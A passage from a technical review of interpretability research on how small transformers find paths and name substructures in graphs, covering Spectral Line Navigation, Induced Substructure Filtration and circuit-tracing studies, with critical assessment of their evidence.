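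On the large stars, the model learned to write paths from the centre outwards only when the training data gave every edge in both directions. This may explain why *ALPINE*'s models did so much worse at joining memorised stretches. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that those models trained only on paths and not on separate edges, but *ALPINE*'s training data did include every edge as a one-step path, though only in the edge's own direction. The missing reverse edges therefore seem a more likely reason, although the two studies also used very different graphs.

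Star graphs are easy to map because all that matters is which arm a node belongs to. In a harder version, every node after the centre had two children, so the model had to choose at each step. Accuracy stayed above chance, but it was much lower with whole branches held out than with only end nodes held out, a case where the model had already seen the beginnings of the test paths.

A theoretical follow-up by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, suggests a reason to expect such limits. They studied facts such as a person's birthplace or occupation, and proved that a one-layer transformer can store the facts about *N* subjects and *R* relations with embeddings of only about *R* log *N* numbers each. Each subject's embedding combines the vectors of all its answers, and the feed-forward layer selects the one that answers the question.

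They also froze a trained feed-forward layer and gave it new subject embeddings, constructed for an entirely different set of facts. The layer returned the new facts without retraining, so the facts were in the embeddings and the layer had learned only how to select them.

However, these embeddings hold each subject's immediate answers, not its distance from everything else. For questions that chain *k* relations ("the mother of the wife of x"), Ravfogel and colleagues proved that answering in a single forward pass requires a lot of storage. In their constructions, either the feed-forward layer grows with the total number of facts, or the embedding grows roughly as *R*ᵏ. These questions specify which relation to follow at each step, so answering them is not path-finding. But the result indicates that compact embeddings can't supply multi-step answers for every possible graph. They may work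 for a star because its structure is so simple.

### Distances in a graph the model has never seen

When every prompt contains a new graph, the model can't use a memorised map and has to work out distances from the list of edges. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Journey* that small transformers do this. They trained two-layer decoder-only models to write shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The dataset had about 1 million training questions and 500,000 test questions, and no test graph appeared in training. They shuffled the edges and relabelled the nodes at random so the models wouldn't rely on a particular order or label.

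Accuracy on new graphs was 99.42%. One-layer models could not learn the task. Two-layer models with one, two, four or eight attention heads all learned it, and those with more heads did somewhat better. Their errors were mostly on graphs with many paths only slightly longer than the shortest one.

Two layers are too few to trace most of these paths by backward chaining, because the first layer would bind the edges and the second would then follow only one. Shortest paths in these graphs can have as many as nine edges. However, the graphs are easier than their path lengths suggest, because with ten nodes the lookahead is at most 4.

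The order in which the models learned paths also suggests that they don't trace edges one by one. They first learned single-edge paths, then improved on all longer paths at about the same time. Maltoni and Ferrara's tree model, which does seem to follow edges one by one, learned short paths before long ones.

Cohen and colleagues examined attention in the second layer to see what the models did instead. The prompt has a marker token after every edge. One kind of head attended to the markers of edges at the current node, and another to the markers of edges at the goal. In the four-head model, the first kind's average attention (scaled so that the maximum is 1) was 0.75 for edges at the current node and 0.03 for other edges. The second kind's was 0.87 for edges at the goal and 0.04 for other edges. The one-head model cannot split these roles between heads but still solved the task, so separate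 heads are useful but not essential.

The second layer therefore reads edges, not nodes, and the researchers asked whether the edge vectors encode distances. They compared them with the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of these nodes when their edges share an endpoint. The line graph of the example is a chain:

`(2,4) – (1,2) – (1,3) – (3,5) – (5,6)`

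For 10,000 test graphs, they took the vectors at the edge markers after layer 1 and reduced them to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They measured the distances between edges in this space, averaged over 100 shuffled and relabelled versions of each graph, and compared them with the distances given by the eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian. With four components and four eigenvectors, the cosine similarity between the two sets of distances, which would be 1 if they had the same pattern, was 0.93, 0.91 and 0.91 in the models with one, two and four heads. In the eight-head model it was 0.83 at best.

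### Spectral Line Navigation

From these two findings, Cohen and colleagues constructed a path-finding algorithm that runs without the transformer. They call it Spectral Line Navigation, or SLN. It first gives each edge a position, using eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian. Then, beginning at the start node, it repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

1. Collect the edges at the current node and the edges at the goal.
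2. Measure the distance from every edge in the first group to every edge in the second.
3. Take the edge at the current node that is nearest to any edge at the goal, and move to its other end.

In the example, the second eigenvector of the line graph's Laplacian gives these positions:

| Edge | 2–4 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

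The only edge at the goal is 5–6, so the algorithm runs as follows:

| Current node | Distances to edge 5–6 | Edge taken | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: 1.54; 1–3: 0.95 | 1–3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1–3: 0.95; 3–5: 0.36 | 3–5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3–5: 0.36; 5–6: 0 | 5–6 | 6 |

The published version instead uses the normalised Laplacian, *D*^(−1/2) *L* *D*^(−1/2), which reduces the influence of nodes with many neighbours. It can also use several eigenvectors, so that each edge has several coordinates. Cohen and colleagues found that one eigenvector was enough for roughly 80% of graphs and used more for the others. The algorithm's accuracy on the test set was 99.32%, close to the transformer's 99.42%.

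More eigenvectors do not always help. With the normalised Laplacian, the choice at node 1 of the example comes out like this:

| Eigenvectors used | Distance from 1–2 to 5–6 | Distance from 1–3 to 5–6 | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 | tie |

With two or three eigenvectors, the algorithm steps into the dead end. The later eigenvectors change faster along the chain, and SLN gives them the same weight as the first. Even with one eigenvector, edges 3–5 and 5–6 tie at node 5 because they have the same position, and the algorithm has to break the tie in favour of the goal.

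### Whether the transformer runs this algorithm

Cohen and colleagues plot the number of eigenvectors "needed for SLN to successfully find the shortest path", which suggests that they chose the number for each case by checking against the correct answer. If so, SLN had help from the correct answer that the transformer does not get, and the 99.32% is the share of cases in which some number of eigenvectors works. SLN would probably score lower with a fixed number.

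Similar accuracy would be weak evidence in any case. Ordinary breadth-first search would score 100% on this task, also within one percentage point of the transformer, but that would not show that the transformer runs breadth-first search. A more informative test would check whether SLN and the transformer fail on the same graphs, or choose the same path when several are equally short. Cohen and colleagues do not report such a comparison, whereas Khona and colleagues did compare individual paths.

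The match between the edge vectors and the Laplacian is more direct evidence, but it may have a simpler explanation. If each marker only stored the two nodes of its edge, edges with a node in common would have similar vectors. In graphs of at most ten nodes, that alone might produce a sizeable correlation with distances in the line graph. The study does not report how large that correlation would be. The eight-head model also has the weakest match, although models with more heads were more accurate.

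It is also unclear how the first layer could compute these positions. An eigenvector depends on the structure of the whole graph. But every edge marker is the same token before layer 1, so a head at that position has no node label to use in looking for neighbouring edges. The causal mask also hides any edges listed later. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the mask prevents an exact match, so they averaged over many shuffled versions, but the model has to answer each question from a single ordering.

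They did test one prediction, that a model needs at least as many numbers in its vectors as the graph has edges. A graph of ten nodes can have 45 edges. Models with vectors of 64 numbers or more learned the task, but a model with 32 did not. The smaller model succeeded when the researchers limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges and failed when they allowed 35. This agrees with the prediction, but other methods that pack a whole edge list into one vector might need similar space. SLN needs only one number per edge for most graphs.

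If the requirement holds, the method would scale poorly to larger graphs, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. The study reports results only for graphs of up to ten nodes, compared with up to 41 nodes in Saparov and colleagues' work.

A causal test would change the part of an edge's vector that encodes its position without changing its node labels. SLN predicts that swapping the positions of edges 1–2 and 1–3 in this way would make the model move from node 1 to node 2. Cohen and colleagues did not intervene on the edge vectors, so their evidence supports the claim that the model represents something like distance, but not yet the claim that it uses it to choose the next node.

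## Assembling a substructure layer by layer

To move by distance, a model only has to compare the neighbours of one node. To name the four corners of a square, a model must find four nodes whose edges all fit together, and no single corner is the goal. *From Sequence to Structure* (Dai et al., NeurIPS 2025) studies this kind of task. Earlier work on how transformers read graphs had mostly used paths, and Dai and colleagues argued that explanations based on paths might not carry over to the cycles, trees and other shapes in real graphs. They proposed instead that successive layers identify larger and larger nested parts of the target shape, a process they call Induced Substructure Filtration (ISF).

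### How well small models find nine shapes

The models used the GPT-2 design, with two to five layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 384 numbers. The researchers generated over 5 million directed graphs with 4 to 16 nodes and 3 to 120 edges, and no test graph was a relabelled copy of a training graph. In the main experiment, each model's task was to find a single instance of one shape. The prompt contained the graph as an adjacency list, followed by the question.

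The nine shapes have three to five nodes and three to six edges. Their names can mislead, because the edges have directions. The "triangle" consists of A→B, A→C and B→C, so it is not a cycle. The "square" has two routes from A to B, one direct and one through C and D, and the "diagonal" is the same square with an extra edge A→D. The "T-triangle" is a triangle with a tail, and its name comes from an earlier benchmark, *How Do Large Language Models Understand Graph Patterns?* (Dai, Qu and colleagues, 2024). The "F-triangle" has as many nodes and edges as the T-triangle, but its edges point in different directions. The "house" joins a triangle to a square.

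These are the average accuracies over three runs, on 30,000 test graphs per shape:

| Shape | 100,000 training graphs, 2 layers | 100,000, 3 layers | 300,000, 3 layers | 300,000, 4 layers | 400,000, 4 layers | 400,000, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Path | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Square | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
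| Diagonal | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| T-triangle | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| F-triangle | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Diamond | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pentagon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| House | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Some statements in the paper's text do not match these results. Dai and colleagues write that three layers and 100,000 graphs are enough for 99% accuracy on triangles, but the score for that setting is 96.6%. The three-layer model that reached 99.5% was trained on 300,000 graphs. They also write that two layers can be enough for 85%, but the best two-layer score is 55%.

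They conclude that larger shapes need more layers, with four layers for four-node shapes and five for five-node shapes. The results support a looser link between size and layers. With 300,000 training graphs, adding a fourth layer raised accuracy on squares from 72% to 94% but made no difference on triangles, where accuracy was already high with three. But accuracy on pentagons passed 85% with four layers. And with 100,000 graphs and three layers, accuracy was higher on both five-node shapes than on any four-node shape except the path, so the number of nodes can't be all that makes a shape hard.

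More training data can also make up for having fewer layers. Three-layer models found 16% of diamonds after training on 100,000 graphs and 62% after training on 300,000. The deeper models were also bigger, since each extra layer of this width adds about 1.8 million parameters. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) separated depth from size by holding the total at about 100,000 parameters. Its models ranged from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40, and all did about equally well at judging whether a graph is connected and at counting triangles and four-node cycles. This result may not apply to extraction, because counting a shape is easier than naming its nodes and these models received a whole row of the adjacency matrix per token. Still, it shows why experiments that credit a gain to extra layers need to control for size.

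### A series of nested parts

ISF has a precise form. Let *G* be a graph with *n* nodes and *H* the target shape with *k* nodes. A *k*-node *m*-filtration is a series of *m* non-empty sets of the shape's nodes, each containing the one before, with the whole shape as the last:

*V*₁ ⊆ *V*₂ ⊆ … ⊆ *V*ₘ = all *k* nodes of *H*

Each set defines the part of the shape made up of those nodes and all the shape's edges between them. For the path A→B→C→D, one possible filtration is {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}. In the example graph, the path matches nodes 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the nested parts are {1, 3}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 3, 5, 6}.

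To keep track of matches, Dai and colleagues define an isomorphism indicator tensor, a table with *k* dimensions and one entry for every ordered choice of *k* nodes:

T(*j*₁, …, *j*ₖ) = 1 if the nodes are all different and every edge *p*→*q* of the shape has a matching edge *j*ₚ→*j*_q in the graph

All other entries are 0 or negative. This definition allows the graph to have extra edges among the chosen nodes. If the example graph also had an edge 1→6, nodes 1, 3, 5 and 6 would still count as a path. The proofs use this looser rule, although the word "induced" suggests a stricter one, under which the extra edge would rule out the match.

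The main theorem says that for any filtration with *m* steps, some transformer with *m* + 2 layers can identify the parts in order. It has a fixed number of attention heads and vectors of order *n*ᵏ numbers, and layer *i* + 2 outputs the table of matches for part *i*. On the example graph, the three tables would be:

| Layer | Part of the shape | Entries in the table | Entries equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
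| 3 | A→B | 6² = 36 | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5), (5, 6) |
| 4 | A→B→C | 6³ = 216 | (1, 2, 4), (1, 3, 5), (3, 5, 6) |
| 5 | A→B→C→D | 6⁴ = 1,296 | (1, 3, 5, 6) |

The network keeps every partial match anywhere in the graph and drops those that cannot continue, rather than growing one path outwards from node 1.

### How the proof builds the shape

The first two layers turn the text into an adjacency matrix. In layer 1, attention performs edge binding, and the feed-forward layer then writes a 1 into each edge's slot in a vector of *n*² numbers. In layer 2, the last token of the graph averages and rescales all these vectors, so one position holds the whole matrix. The rescaling formula in the proof gives 1 for missing edges and 0 for real ones, but subtracting the result from 1 corrects this. The network does the same for the description of the shape.

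In each later layer, attention copies the two matrices forward, and the feed-forward layer updates the table of matches:

T_new = T_old + sum over new pairs *x*, *y* of ( *A*_H(*x*, *y*) · *A*_G(*j*ₓ, *j*ᵧ) − *A*_H(*x*, *y*) ) − (1 if any node repeats)

*A*_H and *A*_G are the adjacency matrices of the shape and the graph. Each edge that the shape requires and the graph lacks subtracts 1. For example, the partial match (1, 2, 4) has the value 1 after layer 4. Extending it to (1, 2, 4, 6) requires an edge 4→6, which the graph lacks, so the new entry is 1 − 1 = 0.

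Attention collects the whole graph in one place, and the feed-forward layers do all the assembling. The deduction heads in the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues work very differently, using attention to find each edge in the prompt.

The formula also works for any number of new nodes, so the shape does not have to grow in small steps. In their next proof, Dai and colleagues set *m* = 1, obtain the complete table of matches in a single step, and read the answer off the one entry equal to 1. The proof shows that a fixed number of layers is enough for a shape of any size, so the theory does not predict that larger shapes need deeper models. Its layer counts do not fit the experiments closely either. The researchers describe extracting a square as a filtration with three steps, for which the theorem uses five layers, but their four-layer models found up to 96% of the squares.

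### The width the theorem asks for

For a five-node shape in a graph of 16 nodes, *n*ᵏ is 16⁵ = 1,048,576, and even for a triangle it is 16³ = 4,096. The trained models had vectors of 384 numbers. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude, and a network can sometimes pack more facts into a vector than it has numbers, but the trained models cannot hold these tables in the form that the proof describes. The theorem shows that a transformer can extract shapes in this way, but not how the trained models do it.

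The gap is wider in the molecule experiments. Dai and colleagues also trained models to point out groups of atoms in molecules, with each atom's element written next to its number. Accuracy was 92% for hydroxyl groups in molecules of up to 9 atoms (leaving out hydrogen). In molecules of up to 121 atoms, it was 92% for carboxyl groups and 72% for benzene rings. A benzene ring has six carbon atoms, and there are 121⁶, or about 3 trillion, ways to fill six positions from 121 atoms if repeats are allowed. The adjacency matrix alone has 14,641 entries. Most pairs of atoms share no bond, so a model could store far less than the full matrix, but it would then be using a different method from the one in the proof.

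Yehudai and colleagues proved that a much narrower transformer with a fixed number of layers can count the copies of any *k*-node shape, using vectors of order *n*^(2−1/*k*). If we ignore constant factors, that is about 147 numbers per vector for *n* = 16 and *k* = 5. The method divides the search among the tokens. To count triangles among 64 nodes, it would split the nodes into four groups of 16. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to choose a group for each corner, so each of the 64 tokens can handle one combination by collecting the edges between those groups and counting the triangles there.

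Yehudai and colleagues also observe that a vector with *n*² numbers can record an entire graph, so a sufficiently powerful feed-forward layer can then solve any task. A 16-node graph takes 256 numbers, which would fit in the trained models' 384-number vectors. Both arguments assume that a feed-forward layer can compute any function of its input, which is a strong assumption for a small network. But they show that, in principle, extraction requires neither enormous vectors nor layers that add the shape piece by piece.

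### Clusters that form before the answer

The direct evidence for ISF comes from plots of the models' internal vectors. For the square task, Dai and colleagues took the vector at the last token of the graph after each layer, reduced it to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together, and coloured each point by the correct answer. In layer 2, graphs with the answer 2431 began to gather near graphs with the answers 0431 and 2413. In layer 3, they moved closer to the 0431 graphs, whose answer ends in the same three nodes. After the final layer, each answer had its own cluster.

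The final picture suggests that the model has worked out the answer before it writes the answer's first token. It can start before reading the question because the question never changes in this experiment. The paper also reports similar clusters in a fine-tuned Llama model.

Clustering in the earlier layers is weaker evidence of assembly. The answers 2431 and 2413 contain the same four nodes in a different order, so vectors that recorded only which nodes matter would be close together. Two graphs whose squares share three corners also tend to share edges, which would bring their vectors closer even if the model had only stored the edge list. A comparison with an untrained model, or with the adjacency matrices, would show how much clustering to expect without any assembly.

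ISF also predicts that a middle layer holds all the partial matches, including those that never become full matches, such as 1→2→4 in the example graph. The pictures do not address this prediction. A linear probe could test for these partial matches, and causal scrubbing between graphs that share them could then show whether the model uses them.

As of late 2026, no such test of ISF seems to have appeared. Newer work on the task has taken other approaches. *End-to-End Subgraph Detection with GraphDETR* (2026), for example, presents a purpose-built detector that encodes the graph with a graph neural network, in which neighbouring nodes exchange information directly. A fixed number of learned queries are then each used to predict one shape and the nodes it occupies. This may be a better way to find shapes, but it doesn't show how a decoder-only transformer reads an edge list.

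*Graph for LLM (1)* (2025), a blog post by an author of the original study, describes ISF more loosely as a process in which each layer "absorbs at least one node in parallel". This version is hard to refute because a model that finds a five-node shape in three layers fits it as well as one that needs five layers. The post also expands the abbreviation differently, as "Intra-Sample Fusion".

### Several shapes in one graph

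If the layers keep every partial match, finding several copies of a shape should be little harder than finding one. Dai and colleagues trained four-layer models on graphs with up to five triangles or up to five squares, and the models had to list them all. Accuracy was above 85% for both shapes and hardly depended on how many there were.

The proof for this case adds a running count. Suppose the question asks for every chain of three nodes in the example graph. The table has three entries equal to 1, and adding them up in order gives them numbers:

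| Match | Number |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4) | 1 |
| (1, 3, 5) | 2 |
| (3, 5, 6) | 3 |

The model then outputs matches 1, 2 and 3 in order, using its position in the answer to track its progress.

In another experiment, each four-layer model learned two shapes, and each question specified which to find. The pairs were triangle and square, which differ in the number of nodes; the two tailed triangles, which differ only in the direction of their edges; and square and path, which differ in whether the shape closes up. The models did well on these too. In the model that had learned triangles and squares, the answers for triangles had often formed clusters by layer 3, while those for squares took longer.

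This is better evidence for a link between shape and depth than the comparison across models, because triangles and squares pass through the same layers of the same network. But we would also expect this result if triangles were simply easier for the model to learn, and they needed so little training that the researchers included only one for every six squares.

### What the model takes from the question

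In the proof, the network reads the shape's edges from the question and compares them with the graph. Dai and colleagues checked whether trained models do this by changing the question. They trained a model on triangles and squares, with some questions naming the shape and others spelling out its connections, such as `A : B C , B : C` for a triangle. Then they replaced the description with its punctuation alone, or with a single letter:

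| Question | Accuracy on triangles | Accuracy on squares |
|---|---|---|
| The shape's name | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Its connections | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Its connections with the letters rearranged | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Only the colons and commas | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| The letter C | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The letter D | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The punctuation is nearly enough to identify the shape, because a square's description has one more comma than a triangle's. The letter D also indicates a square, because a triangle uses only A, B and C. The researchers conclude that the models rely on a few key tokens and do not build up the shape from its description.

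The letter C occurs in the descriptions of both shapes, so it doesn't identify which one to find. A model that always chose the same shape would do badly on the other, as happened with D. With C, the model was right more than 70% of the time on both, so it seems to have inferred from the graph which shape to name.

A second model, trained on diagonals and squares, also associated single letters with shapes. Given only an A, it found 86% of the diagonals and 13% of the squares. Given only a C, it found 30% of the diagonals and 91% of the squares. Its accuracy on diagonals was 91% when the question named the shape but 23% when the question used one version of the shape's connections, although the text reports over 70% for every such question.

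So these models get the graph from the prompt, but they have stored the shape in their weights. Because there are only two shapes to choose from, the question only has to convey one bit, and training gives a model no reason to use the rest of it. The theorem covers a more capable model, which could find a shape it had never seen from a description. Testing for that ability would require descriptions of shapes that never occurred in training.

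In a small experiment on graphs of up to eight nodes, models could extract triangles, squares and pentagons from both edge lists and adjacency lists, but they needed more layers with edge lists. The theory treats the formats as equivalent because two layers can convert either into the same adjacency matrix. Dai and colleagues suspect the difference comes from length. With every possible edge present, a graph of eight nodes takes 167 tokens as an edge list and 79 as an adjacency list. (Their formula gives 120 for the adjacency list, but their definition of the format gives 79.) An adjacency list also puts all of a node's outgoing edges side by side, which leaves the model less gathering to do.

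### Writing out the parts first

If a model assembles complex shapes from simple ones, it might help to let it write down the simple ones. In a method that Dai and colleagues call Thinking-in-Substructures, the model first lists the instances of each component, then a marker, then the final answer. For a house, it would list triangles and squares. With 100,000 training graphs, accuracy rose as follows:

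| Shape | Layers | Answer only | Components first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 3 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Diamond | 3 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Diamond | 4 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| A shape with three components | 3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| A shape with three components | 4 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The largest gain, 46 points for the diagonal with three layers, depends on a low starting point. In the main experiment, a three-layer model trained on the same number of graphs found 44% of diagonals without help, so the gain may be closer to 22 points. The other gains are substantial, except for the most complex shape.

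In the proof, this method reduces the required width from order *n*ᵏ to roughly *n*^*q*, where *q* is the size of the largest component. For the house, the largest component is a square, so the width falls from 16⁵ to 16⁴, or 65,536. The bound assumes that there are few components and that each occurs only a few times in the graph. Dividing the shape into smaller components lowers *q*, but smaller components occur more often, so the model has more combinations to check.

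In the last step of the proof, the network tries every combination of one instance per component and keeps the one whose shared nodes match. This resembles path merging more than filtration, because it joins separate parts at their shared nodes rather than extending a single part step by step.

The improvement doesn't show how a model works when it answers directly. Writing out components can give the model 150 or more extra tokens, each with its own forward pass, and training also corrects its intermediate steps. Many kinds of model benefit from such help, however they work internally.

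### Whether a path is a substructure

In these experiments, the model has to find a fixed pattern, a chain of a given length anywhere in the graph, and every training graph contains one. In path-finding, by contrast, the model is given the two endpoints but not the length. On the example graph, the route from 1 to 6 is the only chain of four nodes, so its length is enough to identify it. For the route from 1 to 5, the model would have to determine that the path has three nodes, and then pick 1→3→5 over 1→2→4 and 3→5→6.

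A filtration becomes a breadth-first search that remembers whole routes if the network keeps only the partial matches that begin at the start node. With node 1 as the start, the network goes from (1, 2) and (1, 3) to (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 5), and then to (1, 3, 5, 6). If it starts at the goal, node 6, the nested parts are {6}, {5, 6}, {3, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 6}. Deduction heads collect the same nodes in the same order. Path merging also gives node 6 this series of sets when each set holds the nodes that lead to it.

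The definition of a filtration is therefore broad enough to include all three, so finding nested parts in a model that solves path problems would not show which algorithm it runs. To identify the algorithm, we would need to know whether attention or the feed-forward layers find the next node, whether the layers hold matches unrelated to the goal, and whether the parts grow by one node per layer or double in size.

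It also makes sense to treat paths as a special case, because each new node on a path has to connect only to the node before it. A search can therefore discard the intermediate nodes. For example, a model can store that node 3 leads to node 6 without storing that node 5 lies between them. A square has to close, so a model that has followed A→C→D must also keep track of B, the other node A points to, in order to find an edge from D to B.

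Ignoring this difference would require a far larger table. Saparov and colleagues trained models on graphs of 41 nodes with paths of up to 20 edges. A reachability matrix for such a graph has 41² = 1,681 entries, while a table of matches for a path of 21 nodes would have 41²¹, a number with 34 digits. This supports Dai and colleagues' doubt that explanations of path-finding extend to other shapes, but it also counts against using the full filtration to explain path-finding. The experiments fit this reasoning, since the path was much easier to extract than the square, although the path also has one edge fewer.

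The post *Graph for LLM (1)* also connects the two tasks by describing edges as "2-node patterns", which makes edge search the simplest case of extracting shapes. It gives this as the reason two layers are enough for simple path problems. But in the extraction experiments, two-layer models named the right path in only 55% of graphs. To test whether the tasks share a mechanism, researchers could train one model on both and check whether disabling the parts it uses for shapes also stops it from finding paths. Dai and colleagues compared the two tasks in their later circuit-tracing study, but they used models set up separately for each.

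## Token merging and structural memorisation: a proposed common account

Researchers have mostly studied path-finding and shape-naming in separate models and with different methods, which may partly explain why their accounts of the two tasks differ. In September 2025, Dai and colleagues applied one method to both tasks in a short workshop paper, *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*. They proposed that both tasks rely on token merging, in which the model gathers the tokens relevant to a prediction into one position, and structural memorisation, in which it recalls edges from its training data.

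### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic for language models. It explains one output token at a time with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps inside the model that led to that token. (This is not the graph in the prompt.) There are four steps:

1. Train the transcoders, the sparse stand-ins for the feed-forward layers. From a layer's input *x*, a transcoder computes features *a* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x*), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and predicts the layer's output as *W*_dec *a*.
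2. Build the attribution graph. The researcher runs one prompt with transcoders in place of the feed-forward layers, adds back the transcoders' errors, and holds the attention weights fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. It equals the activity of the earlier feature times a fixed weight.
3. Prune it. The researcher scales the weights entering each feature so that their absolute values sum to 1, and collects them in a matrix *A*. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … then measures influence along routes of every length. Ameisen and colleagues keep the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine features out of ten.
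4. Read it. Every remaining feature belongs to one layer and one token position, so the graph shows which tokens feed the output and where they meet.

Ameisen and colleagues treat attribution graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. On 20 prompts, they disabled features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence estimated from the graphs.

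### Three tasks on parts of a larger graph

Dai and colleagues used GPT-2 models with five layers, rotary position encoding and vectors of 96 numbers, or 192 in one comparison. For each task, they generated a large backbone graph and used small subgraphs of it in the prompts. A graph's density is the share of its possible edges that exist.

| Task | Nodes in backbone | Density | Most nodes in a prompt | Accuracy |
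|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a path | 50 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Find a path, large backbone | 3,000 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Find a path with attributes | 30 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Name the nodes of a shape | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.92 |

In the task with attributes, every node has a number and a letter. A prompt might list the edges `1A 1B | 1B 2A | 2A 2B` and ask for the path from 1B to 2B, which is `1B 2A 2B`.

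The researchers' main example is a path from node 4 to node 7, where the answer is 4→5→7. They use the trace to explain why the model predicts 5 after 4. In their account, the model merges the edges 4→5 and 5→7, which identifies node 5 as the next step towards the goal.

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same group, describes a similar trace in more detail. The trace comes from a five-layer model that reached 98% accuracy after training on 100,000 ten-node graphs. Node 4 merges with node 5 at layer 3, and the last position then receives a signal that the edge 4→5 exists. The merge resembles edge binding, although Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model binds its edges in layer 1.

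The example doesn't show that the model combines the two edges, because both contain the answer. If the model copied 5 from each place where it occurs, both edges would still contribute to the output. To test whether the model combines them, the researchers would have to change one edge and check whether the other's contribution changes too.

The traces for the other tasks look similar. For the path 5C→8C→8A, the edge from 5C to 8C stands out when the model predicts the 8 of 8C. For a shape with nodes 27, 23 and 40, the tokens for 23 and 40 merge into a token for 27. Because of the causal mask, this occurrence of 27 must come after the other two tokens.

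### How often tokens merge, and in which layer

To go beyond single cases, Dai and colleagues defined a score:

S_E = N_select / N_pred

N_pred is the number of tokens that the trace picks out, and N_select is the number of those that are evidence for the prediction, such as the tokens of an edge on the path. In the task with attributes, S_E was 0.94. The researchers also counted the layers in which attributes from the start node, the goal node and the whole edge merged:

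| Layer | Start node | Goal node | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 39 | 40 | 39 |
| 3 | 225 | 218 | 222 |
| 4 and output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 264 | 264 | 264 |

In each column, between 83% and 85% of the merges happened in layer 3. This regularity is the study's best evidence that the traces reflect something systematic.

The score is harder to interpret. It measures only precision, so a trace that includes one relevant token and omits all the others still scores 1. It also needs a baseline, because picking edges at random could score around 0.5. Five nodes with a density of 0.2 have about four directed edges, and a path such as 5C→8C→8A uses two of them. The study reports no score for random tokens or for an untrained model, whereas Saparov and colleagues ran their analysis on an untrained model and found almost no path merging.

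For shapes, S_E stayed stable when the researchers relaxed the pruning and kept many more tokens. They take this as a sign that merging is consistent. But at a density of 0.1, five nodes have about two directed edges on average, and a triangle alone needs three. A prompt that contains a triangle may contain little else, so almost any token could count as relevant.

The shape results are also inconsistent about which layers merging occurs in. In the example with nodes 27, 23 and 40, the researchers describe merging as more prominent in the upper layers, but their counts over many graphs show many merges in the shallow layers and none in layer 4 or at the output.

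In the path task, many relevant edges appeared in layers 1 and 2 at a density of 0.4, while at 0.6 the model relied more on layer 3. Dai and colleagues conclude that merging moves to later layers as graphs become denser, but they compared only two densities. With ten nodes, raising the density from 0.4 to 0.6 lengthens the edge list from 36 to 54 directed edges. It also gives each node more edges, so a search has more candidates to sort through. The results do not show which of these changes delays the merging.

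### Recalling neighbours from a single node

The evidence for structural memorisation comes partly from an experiment on the backbone of 3,000 nodes, in which a node has about six outgoing edges. After training a model to find paths, Dai and colleagues gave it a single node with no edge list and compared its next-token predictions with that node's neighbours in the backbone. Precision was high, meaning that most of the nodes it predicted were real neighbours.

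They then traced which layers contributed. When the prompt was node 331, its neighbour 1381 already appeared in the embedding and the first layers, while its neighbour 1203 needed contributions from every layer. Recall was spread fairly evenly over the layers when the model used vectors of 96 numbers, but with 192 numbers the embedding layer alone captured all the neighbours, although overall recall was similar.

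This agrees with *ALPINE*'s finding that, when a graph is stored in the weights, a wider embedding can hold a more exact table of its edges. But it does not show that the model uses what it has memorised when the prompt lists the edges. Both the edge lists and the answers in the training data put nodes directly before their neighbours, so a model can learn which tokens tend to follow which without using that knowledge to choose a path.

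### Learning the backbone before the prompt

An experiment that tracked the model during training gives better evidence that memory affects the answers. Dai and colleagues scored paths in three ways. Local accuracy requires every edge to be in the prompt, while exist accuracy requires only that every edge be in the backbone. For global accuracy, the model must write a correct path in the backbone when given a start and a goal but no edges.

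Suppose the backbone is the example graph plus an edge 4→6, and the prompt lists only the original five edges. For a path from 1 to 6, the first two measures give:

| Answer | Local | Exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 3 5 6 | correct | correct |
| 1 2 4 6 | wrong | correct |
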